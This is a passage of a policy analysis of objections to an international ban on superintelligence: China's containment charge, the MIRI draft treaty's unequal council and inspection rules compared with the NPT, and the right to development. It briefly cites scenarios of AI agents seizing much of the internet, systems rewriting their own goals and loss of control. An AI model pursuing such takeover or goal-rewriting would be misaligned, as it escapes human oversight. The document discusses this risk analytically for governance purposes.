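Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, came closer to the containment charge at the Security Council on 23 September. dpa-AFX quotes him attacking "certain major Powers" for trying to keep their technological edge through monopoly, in pursuit of "digital hegemony". He objected to technology blocs that press other countries to avoid Chinese products, and warned that incompatible standards would endanger global security. His complaint was about market power and alliances, and in the reported remarks he did not discuss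 slowing AI or banning any part of it. He also wanted large technology companies to be regulated by law.

### Newspapers and advisers

In an editorial published the day after Amodei's essay, the Global Times, which belongs to the Communist Party's newspaper *People's Daily*, called his proposal a "Cold War playbook" whose real purpose was to "curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026) reports that the Global Times also accused Amodei of wanting to "strangle" Chinese AI first, to widen the gap, and to negotiate a slowdown with Beijing only afterwards. The Global Times listed three measures as evidence: a ban on selling China powerful chips and chipmaking machinery, action against distillation (training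 a model on the answers of a stronger one), and tighter security to stop the theft of model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned.

The editorial also argued on safety grounds that shutting China out would raise the costs of trial and error and the risk of losing control of AI. This is plausible up to a point, since laboratories that do not talk to each other may repeat each other's accidents.

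Three days later the same newspaper published *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), which quotes Chinese experts who see the same motive in both American camps. They say that officials who refuse a moratorium want to preserve American dominance, and that executives who want a slowdown are trying to stop competitors from catching up. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, predicted that no company would actually slow down, because each wants the others to slow while it keeps going. If both speeding up and slowing down count as containment, no American decision about speed could disprove the charge, though a change in American chip policy might.

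Another state newspaper, *China Daily*, mocked a global safety framework without China as "not quite global", but it also supported the planned safety talks between the two governments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. The newspaper was partly objecting to China's exclusion, which an invitation to negotiate could address.

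The advisers' arguments were more about development than rivalry. At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December (date from Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*), Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national AI advisory committee, said that "Development is paramount". Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, which relays a South China Morning Post report, adds that he did not want regulators to curb progress over any single worry. Another panellist, Gong Ke, said that evidence and market forces, not powerful figures with vested interests, should set the pace of AI. Both men are influential, but neither was announcing government policy.

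### Slowing down while withholding the chips

The charge that a slowdown is containment rests on three premises: the people who want a slowdown also want to cut off China's chip supply, a freeze now would preserve the American lead, and AI can be made safe without slowing its development.

The premise about chips is well supported in Amodei's case. Stan reports that his essay urged the American government to deny China powerful AI chips and the machinery for making them, and to act against smuggling and remote use of data centres abroad. The essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*

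His company had held this view for some time. Testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) said that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. In May 2026 Anthropic published *2028: Two Scenarios for Global AI Leadership*, which argues that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for China's ruling party to catch up. In one of its scenarios, the United States is 12 to 24 months ahead. Liang and Hu (2026), in *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety*, objected that the company was advising Washington to slow China's AI instead of encouraging dialogue. The containment reading was therefore circulating months before anyone proposed pacing the frontier.

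Amodei can reply that his requests for a slowdown and for chip controls belong together. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) explains that he accepts that democratic countries can slow down on their own only as far as the American lead allows. A laboratory that is seven months ahead can use some of that time for safety work without falling behind, and chip controls would lengthen its lead. He also proposes increasingly ambitious forms of coordination with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. His wish to slow down may therefore be entirely sincere.

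Many Chinese observers doubt that American AI executives mean what they say. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) describes explaining to a Chinese man who works closely with AI researchers that Amodei simply thinks democracies should dominate a technology that might multiply national power. The man found this almost too simple to be true. Zhang thinks analysts in Beijing look for American executives' motives in company accounts and opinion polls, and often miss how deeply the executives believe what they say.

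If she is right, some of the hostility comes from a misunderstanding, but correcting it would do little to solve the chip problem. Export controls hold back Chinese laboratories whether supporters of the controls fear extinction or lost sales, and planners in Beijing have to deal with that effect.

The premise is much weaker as an objection to a prohibition treaty. MIRI openly accepts that its draft agreement would give up the American lead, and the agreement's restrictions on chip sales apply to countries that refuse to join. China could still worry that every transfer of chipmaking machinery would need the consent of an Executive Council on which the United States has a veto. China would also have a veto and could block machines bound for factories that supply American companies. But those factories are already ahead, so if both sides used their vetoes freely, the current ranking in chipmaking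 would tend to persist.

American practice is also less strict than the word "containment" suggests. VOA notes that Washington licenses some sales of Nvidia's H200 processors to China. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) mentions public reports that Beijing was itself considering limits on the export of its most advanced models. If Beijing adopts them, it will have a harder time arguing that export controls are by themselves a sign of bad faith.

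### Would a freeze preserve the American lead?

Estimates of the American lead vary. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind. An executive at Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese company that sells AI services, told a conference that China was only "100 days behind" in frontier models but still lagged in computing power, South China Morning Post (2026) reports. Qi cites the Stanford AI Index, which found a gap of just 2.7% in overall performance between the best American and Chinese models, though this figure cannot be converted directly into months.

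If American laboratories halved their speed while Chinese ones kept theirs, a lead of six and a half months would disappear in thirteen. This is why some American critics make the opposite charge, that a slowdown would help China. Leavy (2026) makes it in the title *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, and the Washington Examiner's *America's AI doomers are doing Beijing's work* accuses Bernie Sanders of helping the Chinese leadership to slow America down. According to Mint, Trump said that critics of AI were playing into the hands of people who do not want it to happen, and that these "could also be China".

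ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese laboratories could keep up their pace if American ones slowed down, because they learn from American work by distilling models, copying proven methods and reading published research. Without that help, ChinaTalk estimates, China would be 13 to 14 months behind. If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese companies would also have to wait six months longer to learn from it, and the gap might barely change. Limits on American computing power would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it.

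The analysis is about the United States slowing down alone, which would require nothing of China. If anything holds China back in that scenario, it is the shortage of chips. A Chinese reader could still take the analysis as confirmation that Americans can slow down and stay ahead.

The effect of a treaty that stopped both countries would depend on what happened to existing models. MIRI's draft would leave them in use but allow almost no changes to them, so the American lead in models would last as long as the ban, perhaps for decades, and a larger stock of chips would let American companies run more copies. Miotti's harsher 2023 treaty would remove most of the lead in models, because both countries would have to switch off their best ones. The United States would still have more computing power, and people in both countries would lose services they already use.

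So a freeze on MIRI's terms would preserve a lead. Whether that makes it a bad bargain for China depends on what would happen otherwise. If AI systems come to do most AI research, the side with more chips could turn a lead of months into one that nobody can overcome, and China would be better off freezing the gap while it is small. But if Chinese companies are about to overtake, a freeze would stop them. The experts Qi quotes are confident that China is closing the gap, and the objection is sound for someone who shares their confidence and thinks a catastrophe is unlikely.

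### Safety without slowing

Gao and Gong both want safety rules. Gao would restrict only systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong compares AI with civil aviation, where strict safety requirements coexist with steady innovation, and wants the law to require companies to report incidents. China's premier, Li Qiang, expressed a similar view officially at a conference in Dalian in June 2026, warning of "risks of losing control of technology" and of serious consequences if governance "fails to keep pace", according to The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'* (2026). A government can keep pace by regulating faster, without slowing developers.

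Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that there is no longer time to rely only on investment in preventing harm. The New Indian Express reports that he fears a swarm of somewhat more capable AI agents could seize much of the internet within six to twelve months. He also blames commercial incentives for a race to the bottom, which would make the market forces that Gong trusts to set the pace part of the problem.

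The aviation comparison supports Gong's argument less than it seems to. Regulators do not let a new airliner carry passengers until it has passed its tests, and they ground a whole fleet when they find a serious fault. Aviation became safe partly because investigators could study each crash and correct its cause, but nobody could do that if a single accident with a superintelligence killed everyone.

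Another difficulty is that a rule that applies only to dangerous systems could take effect too late. Xue Lan, who moderated the Hong Kong panel and heads an AI governance institute at Tsinghua University, cautioned that companies may not know in advance when one of their models will cross the limits set for it. MIRI's drafters give this risk as the reason for setting a ceiling far below the level they consider dangerous.

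Gao's proposal still overlaps with a ban, because he accepts restrictions on systems that can rewrite their own goals, which are close to what campaigners against superintelligence fear. He would define the forbidden systems by what they do, whereas the treaty drafts cap the computing power used to make them. His definition spares ordinary AI, but inspectors would struggle to apply it. As The New Indian Express points out, a data centre where an AI is training its own successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering questions about recipes.

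### What China has accepted

In its own policies, Beijing recognises several of the dangers that Amodei describes. Its internet regulator warns in an updated safety framework that AI could make cyberattacks easier to scale, and calls for monitoring whether the technology might escape human control, Mint reports. China has no comprehensive AI law yet, but the government confirmed in May that it was speeding up work on one.

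Xi Jinping has urged the UN to take a leading role in regulating AI, but China has also launched an institution outside the UN, the World AI Cooperation Organization. The launch took place at a conference in Shanghai, held from 17 to 20 July 2026 according to DigiChina's *Forum*. The organisation is based in Shanghai and has 29 founding signatories, none of them a major Western democracy. Asia Society describes it as an effort to provide infrastructure and skills to the Global South. Joining it therefore doesn't show that a state would accept limits on frontier AI. The organisation does give China partners who expect more AI from Beijing, and a ban might force China to disappoint them.

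After the summit between Xi and Trump in September, China and the United States announced a dialogue on AI risks and a mechanism for notifying each other of AI incidents. Free Press Journal reports that the status of both is unclear, and that Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng did not appear to hold a follow-up meeting during the APEC summit in Shenzhen in November. Bessent's account is the only source for an understanding that month that humans must take part in military decisions. Gong suggested that the two sides start by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report.

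These steps fall far short of a ban, since each leaves China free to build whatever it likes. But they are good evidence that Beijing does not regard all talk of AI danger as an American trick. Its officials accept the danger in general terms and deal with it through standards and dialogue.

In 2023 a group of experts from mainland China and Hong Kong supported the open letter calling for a pause on systems more advanced than GPT-4, according to the South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others*. In an interview with a *People's Daily* commentator about the more recent call to prohibit superintelligence, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences argued that safety should be the top priority. The state-run China Daily published excerpts from the interview in *Superintelligence development* (2026) under the words "Better slow than sorry", with a note that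 the views were not necessarily the newspaper's.

Scientists with such concerns have some access to the government. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a Chinese AI safety association whose leading figures include Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council; Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner. They say the association has official support, which Carnegie Endowment finds credible, although its exact relationship to the state is unclear. Xue's two roles show that some of Beijing's advisers take loss of control seriously, but not that they could persuade the government to stop.

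### What a Chinese signature would probably require

Chinese officials do not appear to have said on what terms they would join a ban, so any account of those terms is inferred from their complaints about weaker proposals.

To answer the charge of containment, a treaty would have to make the United States stop no later than China and let Chinese inspectors confirm it. Ma's prediction that no American company will really slow down shows how little Beijing would trust a voluntary pledge. In a blog post that Zhang translates, DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu wrote that he had no choice but to join the arms race, because other companies would develop their models even if he slacked off. Liu intensely distrusts Anthropic and OpenAI, but his reason for continuing would be much weaker if he could see that they had stopped.

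China would also want relief from chip controls, but Washington would fear that the chips might end up in a secret project. The monitoring in MIRI's draft could make a trade possible, with American companies selling chips to China for use at declared sites that inspectors watch. The two sides would disagree about the order, since China would want the chips before it accepted inspectors and the United States would want the inspectors in place first. They could proceed one monitored site at a time.

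China would probably care about its rank in AI as much as about hardware. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any pacing agreement that puts it permanently in second place. A ban that might last for decades makes this problem worse. Negotiators could let Chinese companies catch up before the freeze, but that would mean training more of the powerful models that the treaty is meant to prevent. Requiring both sides to give up their strongest models would fit the treaty's purpose better, though American companies would have more to lose.

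Salib thinks the United States must also be prepared to threaten to throttle trade to get a deal. The New Indian Express draws a different lesson from a model of the AI race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In that model, a country that is behind stops racing when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, and cutting its chip supply does not have the same effect. Pressure might still bring China to negotiate if Washington promised to lift it once a deal was signed. Without that promise, Beijing would see a threat to trade as more of the containment it already suspects.

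## The objection that a ban would create unequal classes of states

A government might accept that the United States and China sincerely want to prevent superintelligence and still refuse to join them in a treaty, because it would divide the world into a few states that govern AI and many that have to obey. Governments have argued since the 1960s about two-tier treaties, which give some members rights or powers that others are denied, mostly over nuclear weapons.

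This objection is about states having unequal influence over the rules of a ban. Washington could answer China's separate complaint about containment by stopping when China stopped and giving Beijing an equal say, but every other state would still be in the lower tier. The medicines or income that a country might lose under a ban are a matter for the right to development, and a country could be generously compensated for them and still have no influence over the rules.

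Critics argue that states are legally equal and that a prohibition treaty would give some members lasting powers over the others. Those members, they say, would hold these powers because they were strong when the treaty was negotiated, and the rest could neither remove the powers nor leave on reasonable terms. They conclude that a state should reject such a treaty even if its limits are sensible. This conclusion is the weakest part of the argument, since nearly every state has joined the United Nations, whose Charter gives five countries a veto in the Security Council. States accept a lower rank when they get something valuable in return and see no way to get it on equal terms.

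### India and "nuclear apartheid"

The best-known two-tier treaty is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968. It defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which are the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear facilities. In return, they keep the right to civilian nuclear technology, and the five nuclear-weapon states promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, though the treaty sets no deadline for those negotiations.

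India decided not to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It tested a nuclear device in 1974 and five more in May 1998. A few months later Jaswant Singh, a senior adviser to the Indian prime minister, defended the tests in *Against Nuclear Apartheid*, an article in the magazine *Foreign Affairs* (Singh, 1998). He argued that either all states should disarm or all had an equal right to security. If nuclear deterrence worked for Western countries, he asked, why would it not work for India? By his count, most of the world either had nuclear weapons or was protected by an ally's, and only Africa and southern Asia were left out. He called this "a sort of international nuclear apartheid".

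Singh was especially bitter about the treaty's duration. The NPT originally ran for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. Singh thought this made the five arsenals permanently legitimate. He wrote that India could have kept its nuclear option in reserve in a world that had not formally approved of such weapons, but not after 1995.

Singh's account of India's motives is open to doubt. Himal Southasian, a regional magazine, replied that India had been militarily safer before the tests than ten years earlier, and that the campaign against nuclear apartheid had nothing to do with the decision. The Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* attributes the tests to a new consensus among Indian leaders that nuclear weapons were essential to security, and to the public's strong desire for international recognition. Singh also wrote at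 length about China, which had attacked India in 1962 and later helped Pakistan's nuclear programme. The unequal treaty was therefore probably not enough on its own to make India build the bomb, though a desire for recognition is partly a reaction to low status.

India's treatment of other weapons is better evidence that it took the principle seriously. India refused the nuclear ban that exempted five states, but, as Singh points out, it was an original party to the conventions against biological and chemical weapons, which ban them for all states. It later declared and destroyed its own chemical stockpile.

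Despite its inequality, the NPT has about 190 members. Scher and colleagues note that it generally gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear states lower than it might have been. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine do. Alliances and cost also held the number down, so nobody can say how much the treaty contributed. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that North Korea left in 2003, although many members do not recognise its withdrawal.

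That record would not be good enough for a ban on superintelligence. Scher and colleagues argue that a single superintelligence, built anywhere, would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war. Suppose that four capable states stayed outside the treaty, as with the NPT today, and that each had an independent 10% chance of building superintelligence while the ban lasted. The probability that at least one succeeded would be about 34%. Even a drafter with no interest in fairness therefore has a reason to avoid terms that drive capable states away. This reason applies much less to states that could not build superintelligence, and most of the states that complain about exclusion are in that group.

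Equal terms would not guarantee success either. The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons bans nuclear weapons for all its members, but none of the 95 signatories Finke counts has any to give up.

### How the MIRI draft ranks its members

MIRI's draft treaty is modeled on the NPT's preamble but distributes power differently. Its main terms are also more unequal than those of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention.

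| | NPT | Chemical Weapons Convention | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| States with special status | The five that tested before 1967 | None | The United States and China, unless they admit others |
| States that must accept inspection | Those without nuclear weapons | All members | All members, with lighter checks at sensitive sites |
| Who can amend the treaty | A majority of members that includes all five and the IAEA's board; changes bind only states that ratify them | A majority of members, if none votes against | The United States and China; changes bind everyone |
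| Terms for leaving | Three months' notice | 90 days' notice | Twelve months' notice and loss of large chip clusters |

The draft's inspection rules treat members more equally than the NPT's do, because American and Chinese data centres would also come under continuous monitoring. Its amendment rules are harsher, because the United States and China could together change Brazil's obligations without Brazil's consent, whereas an NPT amendment binds only the members that ratify it. Brazil could recommend changes, but the Council could ignore them. If Brazil left the treaty, it would lose its hardware.

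Members would also have unequal access to information. The treaty's technical body would have to give the United States and China everything it learned, unfiltered, including what other members had declared about their chips and training runs. The two countries would use this material for their own verification. Other members would have no comparable right to see the evidence. If the United States and China announced that both were complying, Indonesia's government, for example, would largely have to believe them or rely on its own intelligence services.

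The NPT also describes civilian nuclear technology as an inalienable right of its members, whereas the MIRI draft would let members own large numbers of AI chips only under supervision, and treats this permission as an incentive to join. The Council could also cap the world's annual output of AI chips to stop any state from stockpiling them for a later race. That is a sensible precaution, but it would give two governments control over the supply of a product that all the others buy.

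Singh objected that the nuclear test ban of 1996 could not take effect until 44 named states, including India, had joined, which he regarded as coercion of a country that wanted to stay out. The MIRI draft would go much further against outsiders, since members could cut off a non-member's supply of chips and, as a last resort, bomb its AI facilities. The draft appeals to the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. This argument is strong if a non-member's project could kill everyone. But the members would judge the evidence themselves, and the Council that reviewed an attack afterwards might consist of the two states most likely to have carried it out.

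Scher and colleagues leave the Council's final membership to negotiators and expect states with significant power, or specific leverage over AI development, to get seats. The Council's members would at least pay for the regular budget. Scher and colleagues are realistic about how governments bargain, but they concede the objector's point that a state's rank would depend on its power.

Britain, France and Russia are in the upper tier of the nuclear order but would be in the lower tier of the AI order. The alternative draft with fifteen Council seats would return them to the upper tier, because it gives permanent seats to the five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states. That would exclude India, which has complained about this group since the 1960s.

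### Nobody keeps the weapon

A ban on superintelligence would differ from the NPT because it would apply to every country, including the United States and China, whereas the NPT lets five countries keep nuclear weapons. In that respect the ban resembles the universal disarmament that Singh demanded. An Indian government could not object that two states were denying India a weapon they already had.

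A state could make a narrower complaint, modeled on Pakistan's objection to a proposed treaty on fissile material, the plutonium and enriched uranium used in bombs. That treaty would ban new production but leave existing stocks alone. In a 2025 disarmament statement, Pakistan rejected the proposal, saying it would "perpetuate existing asymmetries" and require no sacrifice from its supporters. An AI treaty that stopped new training above a ceiling but left old models running would similarly let today's leading states keep their models, chips and skilled staff.

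Published weights would reduce the advantage in models, because anyone with enough hardware can run the many powerful models that developers have released. But the leading companies keep most of their best models private, and the MIRI draft gives members no access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. Countries without such models would have to buy services from the companies that own them, perhaps for decades.

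Chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, so the long-run distribution of computing power would depend more on who gets the replacements than on who owns chips today. If the Council capped production and buyers competed on price, rich countries would probably keep most of the hardware. The Council could instead reserve a share for countries that have little hardware, but the draft does not require this.

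Skills would be harder to share. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that a much smaller group is critical to frontier work. Because the draft bans teaching prohibited research, a country without such experts could not lawfully train them. Most of the existing experts would still be available after a five-year ban. Over several decades they would retire, and the gap between countries would narrow as their knowledge faded.

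The inequalities that a ban left in place would matter most if it collapsed. A country that already had large data centres could start training within days, while others would have to build them first. Finke reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months. If AI had by then begun to speed up AI research, a lead of a few months might be decisive. This inequality would still be smaller than the nuclear one, since a country with nuclear weapons can destroy a country without them today.

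Supporters of the ban can also point to the alternative. Without a ban, Scher and colleagues expect a private company to build superintelligence and between one and ten people to control it. If those people kept control, they might gain unrivalled economic and military power. A state that resents a two-member Council should fear this outcome more, because it would create a two-tier world with no review conference and no withdrawal clause. This is the strongest answer to the objection, but it persuades only governments that believe superintelligence is achievable. Governments that consider it a fantasy would still object to the Council and its inspectors, since they don't believe there is anything to prevent.

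### A voice in the rules, or freedom from them

At the UN in September 2026, many governments complained about unequal power over AI. The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026) quotes Bangladesh's foreign minister, who chaired the debate, as saying that 128 delegations raised AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier. None of the speakers below was responding to a proposal for a prohibition treaty. Pakistan's foreign minister was talking about pacing, and the others were talking about AI governance in general.

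The most frequent demand, which Mia Mottley of Barbados also made, was for a part in making the rules. Therese Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told the Security Council that developing countries should not be "mere recipients of standards" that they had too little part in writing. According to Jahangir and Hendrix, South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, asked for an African stake in the rules. The Indian news agency IANS reports that Malaysia's foreign minister complained that other people were making the decisions.

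These speakers still wanted some limits on AI. The prime minister of Belize, John Briceño, warned in the same speech about dependence on rules designed elsewhere and about AI that nobody governs properly, and said that national laws alone could not regulate a technology that crosses every border. Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, went further and said a common legal framework, established through a UN convention on AI, was "long overdue". Erdoğan has complained for years about the privileges of the Security Council's five permanent members, under the slogan that the world is bigger than five. He is therefore unlikely to welcome an arrangement in which two states rule, but his call for a convention shows that he has no general objection to binding international law on AI.

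Pakistan combined both concerns. When Ishaq Dar warned about gatekeeping, he meant that a few countries or companies might use a slowdown to control access to the technology. A year earlier, Defence Minister Khawaja Muhammad Asif had told the Security Council that AI must not become a tool of coercion or "technological monopoly". According to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan pushes for UN oversight of AI* (2025), he also said that states should prohibit applications without meaningful human control. Pakistan evidently accepts that some AI should be illegal, but its record in nuclear diplomacy suggests that it would examine what a ban let the leaders in AI keep before deciding whether to support one.

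India's position is harder to reconcile with a ban. Its external affairs minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to develop its own models and deploy them according to its own priorities, but he did not say how powerful those models should be. At the chip speed MIRI's drafters assume, about 390 H100s could reach the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in a month, and an Indian company could easily afford that many. India could therefore train fairly capable models for its own languages below the ceiling. But the draft's approval rule would let a Chinese inspector stop an Indian company from training such a model in India, and given the two countries' history, no Indian government is likely to accept that. India might object less if neutral inspectors had the same power, though it would still have lost the freedom Jaishankar claimed.

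France also wants its own AI capacity. President Emmanuel Macron said that every region should develop its own computing power and large language models, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). He acknowledged that a race to build frontier models was under way and said France intended to take part, which is incompatible with a low ceiling on AI development. But he also wanted countries to be able to audit the models they use. This would be valuable under a ban too, because a state that cannot examine AI systems itself has to rely on others to detect violations.

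The speeches thus contain two kinds of complaint that call for different answers. Barbados, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and perhaps Türkiye want a voice, and a fairer council might satisfy them. It would do less for India or France, which want to build their own models, including ones that a strict ban would forbid. Winning over the first group would make the treaty more legitimate, but the second group is more able to break it.

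### Who decides when the ban ends

States in the lower tier can accept a temporary disadvantage more easily than a permanent one. MIRI's draft has unlimited duration, although its drafters want the ban to end when AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. They suggest possible conditions for ending it, including years of success in making AI systems behave as intended, a consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, and a global AI project under international monitoring. The draft contains no legal test based on these suggestions. Under its amendment rules, the United States and China would decide together whether to end the ban.

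Either country could therefore keep the ban in force alone by refusing to lift it, even if all other members thought the danger had passed. A country content with its lead might do so. The two could also agree to end the ban while the others still thought it necessary, and perhaps start a joint project that no one else controlled. While the ban lasted, the technical body could authorise exceptions above the ceiling, subject only to the two countries' vetoes.

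Finke looked at eight existing treaties and treaty families, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, and found none that specifies conditions under which the whole treaty ends because it has achieved its purpose. The treaties mostly deal with members that want to leave early. Drafters of an AI ban therefore have little precedent for writing such conditions.

Finke proposes that an agreement to limit AI should last five years. In that time its members would set up an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the limits, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. These conditions would need the members' approval. If the members could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A member could withdraw at four months' notice because of extraordinary events, such as an outsider beginning to catch up. Finke chose four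 months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about that long.

Finke's plan would shift power away from any single state that wanted to prolong the ban. Under MIRI's draft, the ban continues unless members agree to end it, so a veto keeps it in place. Under Finke's plan, the limits would presumably lapse without an agreement to extend them, so a state that wanted to resume development would only have to refuse an extension. Smaller members would gain real influence over how long the limits last, but so would the most reckless member. Finke also recognizes that companies could spend the final years preparing for a burst of development, and that lobbyists could concentrate on the renewal decision. Scher and colleagues doubt that five years would be enough to solve the technical problems.

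Finke's plan keeps some of the tiers. He assumes a pessimistic case in which only the NATO countries and China sign, which would leave India, Brazil and nearly all of Africa outside at first. He also suggests that a designated subset of members might approve the move to the next phase if unanimity proved too difficult. But he expects the founders to press others to join, and his plan does not depend on a small membership.

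The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 shows how a state given a lower rank can leave a treaty when its fixed period ends. The treaty limited American, British and Japanese battleship tonnage in the ratio 5:5:3. The leading navies had to scrap dozens of large warships between them, but many Japanese officers still resented their country's lower figure. After the other powers refused it parity, Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave once the minimum period ended. Finke considers the treaty a relative success, and it restrained battleship building for more than a decade, but a ban on superintelligence would probably have to last longer.

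### Fairer terms and what they would cost

Rotating seats would give more states a turn on the Council, but turns would be rare if it were small. With ten elected seats and two-year terms, 188 states would each serve about once every 38 years. The body that oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention has 41 members, and a council of that size would give each state a turn about once every nine years. That body distributes seats by region and reserves some for countries with large chemical industries. An AI council with a similar system could represent the leading AI states without giving them a veto. A council that large would be slower, though, and some members might use their seats to weaken the limits.

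Negotiators could reduce that risk by making limits easier to tighten than to loosen. A small council could tighten a limit at once in an emergency, but raising a limit or ending the ban would also need a majority of all members. Washington and Beijing could not then release themselves from the treaty while others still felt threatened. This would help a country that wants protection from superintelligence, but not one that wants the ban to end sooner, because it makes the ban harder to lift.

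Equal inspection would require changes to two provisions of MIRI's draft. One requires the Council's consensus for a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at short notice, so the United States or China could block an inspection of itself while Brazil could not. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection that any member requests goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. The great powers have limited their exposure to this rule too. In its 1998 law implementing the convention, the US Congress allowed the president to refuse an inspection that might threaten national security.

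The other provision allows lighter checks at sensitive sites, such as military data centres. It applies to every member, but countries with large armed forces and intelligence services have the most such sites. Scher and colleagues admit that the arrangement could damage the treaty's prospects if states saw it as unfair. Using inspectors from countries without frontier laboratories might partly help, because they would have less use for American or Chinese secrets. But they would need training, and the United States and China would each still fear that its secrets might reach the other.

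At the three-yearly review conferences in MIRI's draft, all members could state their views but would not decide anything. Similar conferences under the NPT have sometimes achieved little, and those of 2015 and 2022 both ended without an agreed final document. The states without nuclear weapons had more leverage in 1995, when the members had to decide the treaty's future. They obtained new promises on disarmament in exchange for extending the treaty indefinitely, but lost most of that leverage once they had agreed to the extension.

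A review date would therefore matter more if something expired on it. The Council's special powers could lapse every few years unless a majority of members renewed them. The limits on AI would stay in force, because letting the ban expire would be dangerous. The United States and China would dislike having to ask for renewal, but they would lose less than it seems, because each could still use its own intelligence services to watch the other, whatever the members decided.

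## The right to development

Developing countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific, which call themselves the Global South in UN debates, can object that a prohibition treaty would violate the human right to development by keeping their people poor for longer than necessary. The objection would still apply if every member had an equal vote on the treaty's rules, because a poor country could still lose the clinics, schools and incomes that its government hoped AI would bring.

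### The Declaration of 1986

Kéba M'baye, a Senegalese jurist, proposed a human right to development in 1972, and African governments wrote it into their regional human rights charter in 1981. The UN General Assembly's *Declaration on the Right to Development* (1986) extended the idea worldwide. Article 1 entitles every person and all peoples to "participate in, contribute to, and enjoy" economic, social, cultural and political development. States have the main duty to create the conditions for this, at home and internationally.

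The Assembly adopted the Declaration by 146 votes to 1. The United States voted against it, and Britain, Japan, West Germany, Israel and four Nordic countries abstained. The international lawyer Subedi's paper *Declaration on the Right to Development* points out that such declarations are not legally binding and that this one does not clearly specify what anyone must do. It adds that the United States restated its opposition at the Rio conference of 1992. A draft convention from 2020 would create binding duties, but only for states that ratified it. A government that invoked the right against a ban would therefore be making a moral and political case more than a legal one.

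African governments have a firmer legal basis for claiming the right to development because the African Charter is a treaty. The African Commission, which hears complaints under the charter, found in 2003 that Burundi, Rwanda and Uganda had violated the right when their forces occupied and plundered eastern Congo. In 2009 it found that Kenya had violated the right by evicting the Endorois, a herding people, from their land. In both cases people had lost something they already had, so the rulings give little support to a right to AI models that nobody has yet trained.

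The right to development also differs from sovereignty, which belongs to states and concerns who decides, because it belongs to people and concerns what happens to them. The two overlap, since Article 1 ties development to self-determination and control over natural resources. But a government that relies on the right to development has to show that a ban would leave its people worse off, not just that foreigners wrote the rules.

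The Declaration also does not create a right to any particular technology. Article 8 lists education, health services, food, housing and employment, and a country can provide these in several ways. Article 1, however, covers the right to contribute to development as well as enjoy it. It can fairly be read to support India's claim to build its own models, on the grounds that people who can only rent foreign models may enjoy development but do not contribute to it. Article 7 helps the supporters of a ban. It calls for disarmament under effective international control and for states to spend the savings on development, especially in poor countries. A treaty that removed a threat to everyone's life and paid poor countries for their cooperation would fit that article fairly well.

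### From a right to develop to a right to advanced AI

The objection is that poor countries have a right to develop and need advanced AI to do so at an acceptable speed, so a prohibition treaty would violate that right by taking advanced AI away from them. This follows only if "advanced AI" means the same thing both times. A health minister who wants advanced AI is probably thinking of a program that reads X-rays where there is no radiologist, while the treaty drafts forbid new general models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The argument also assumes that nothing poor countries received in exchange could make up for the loss.

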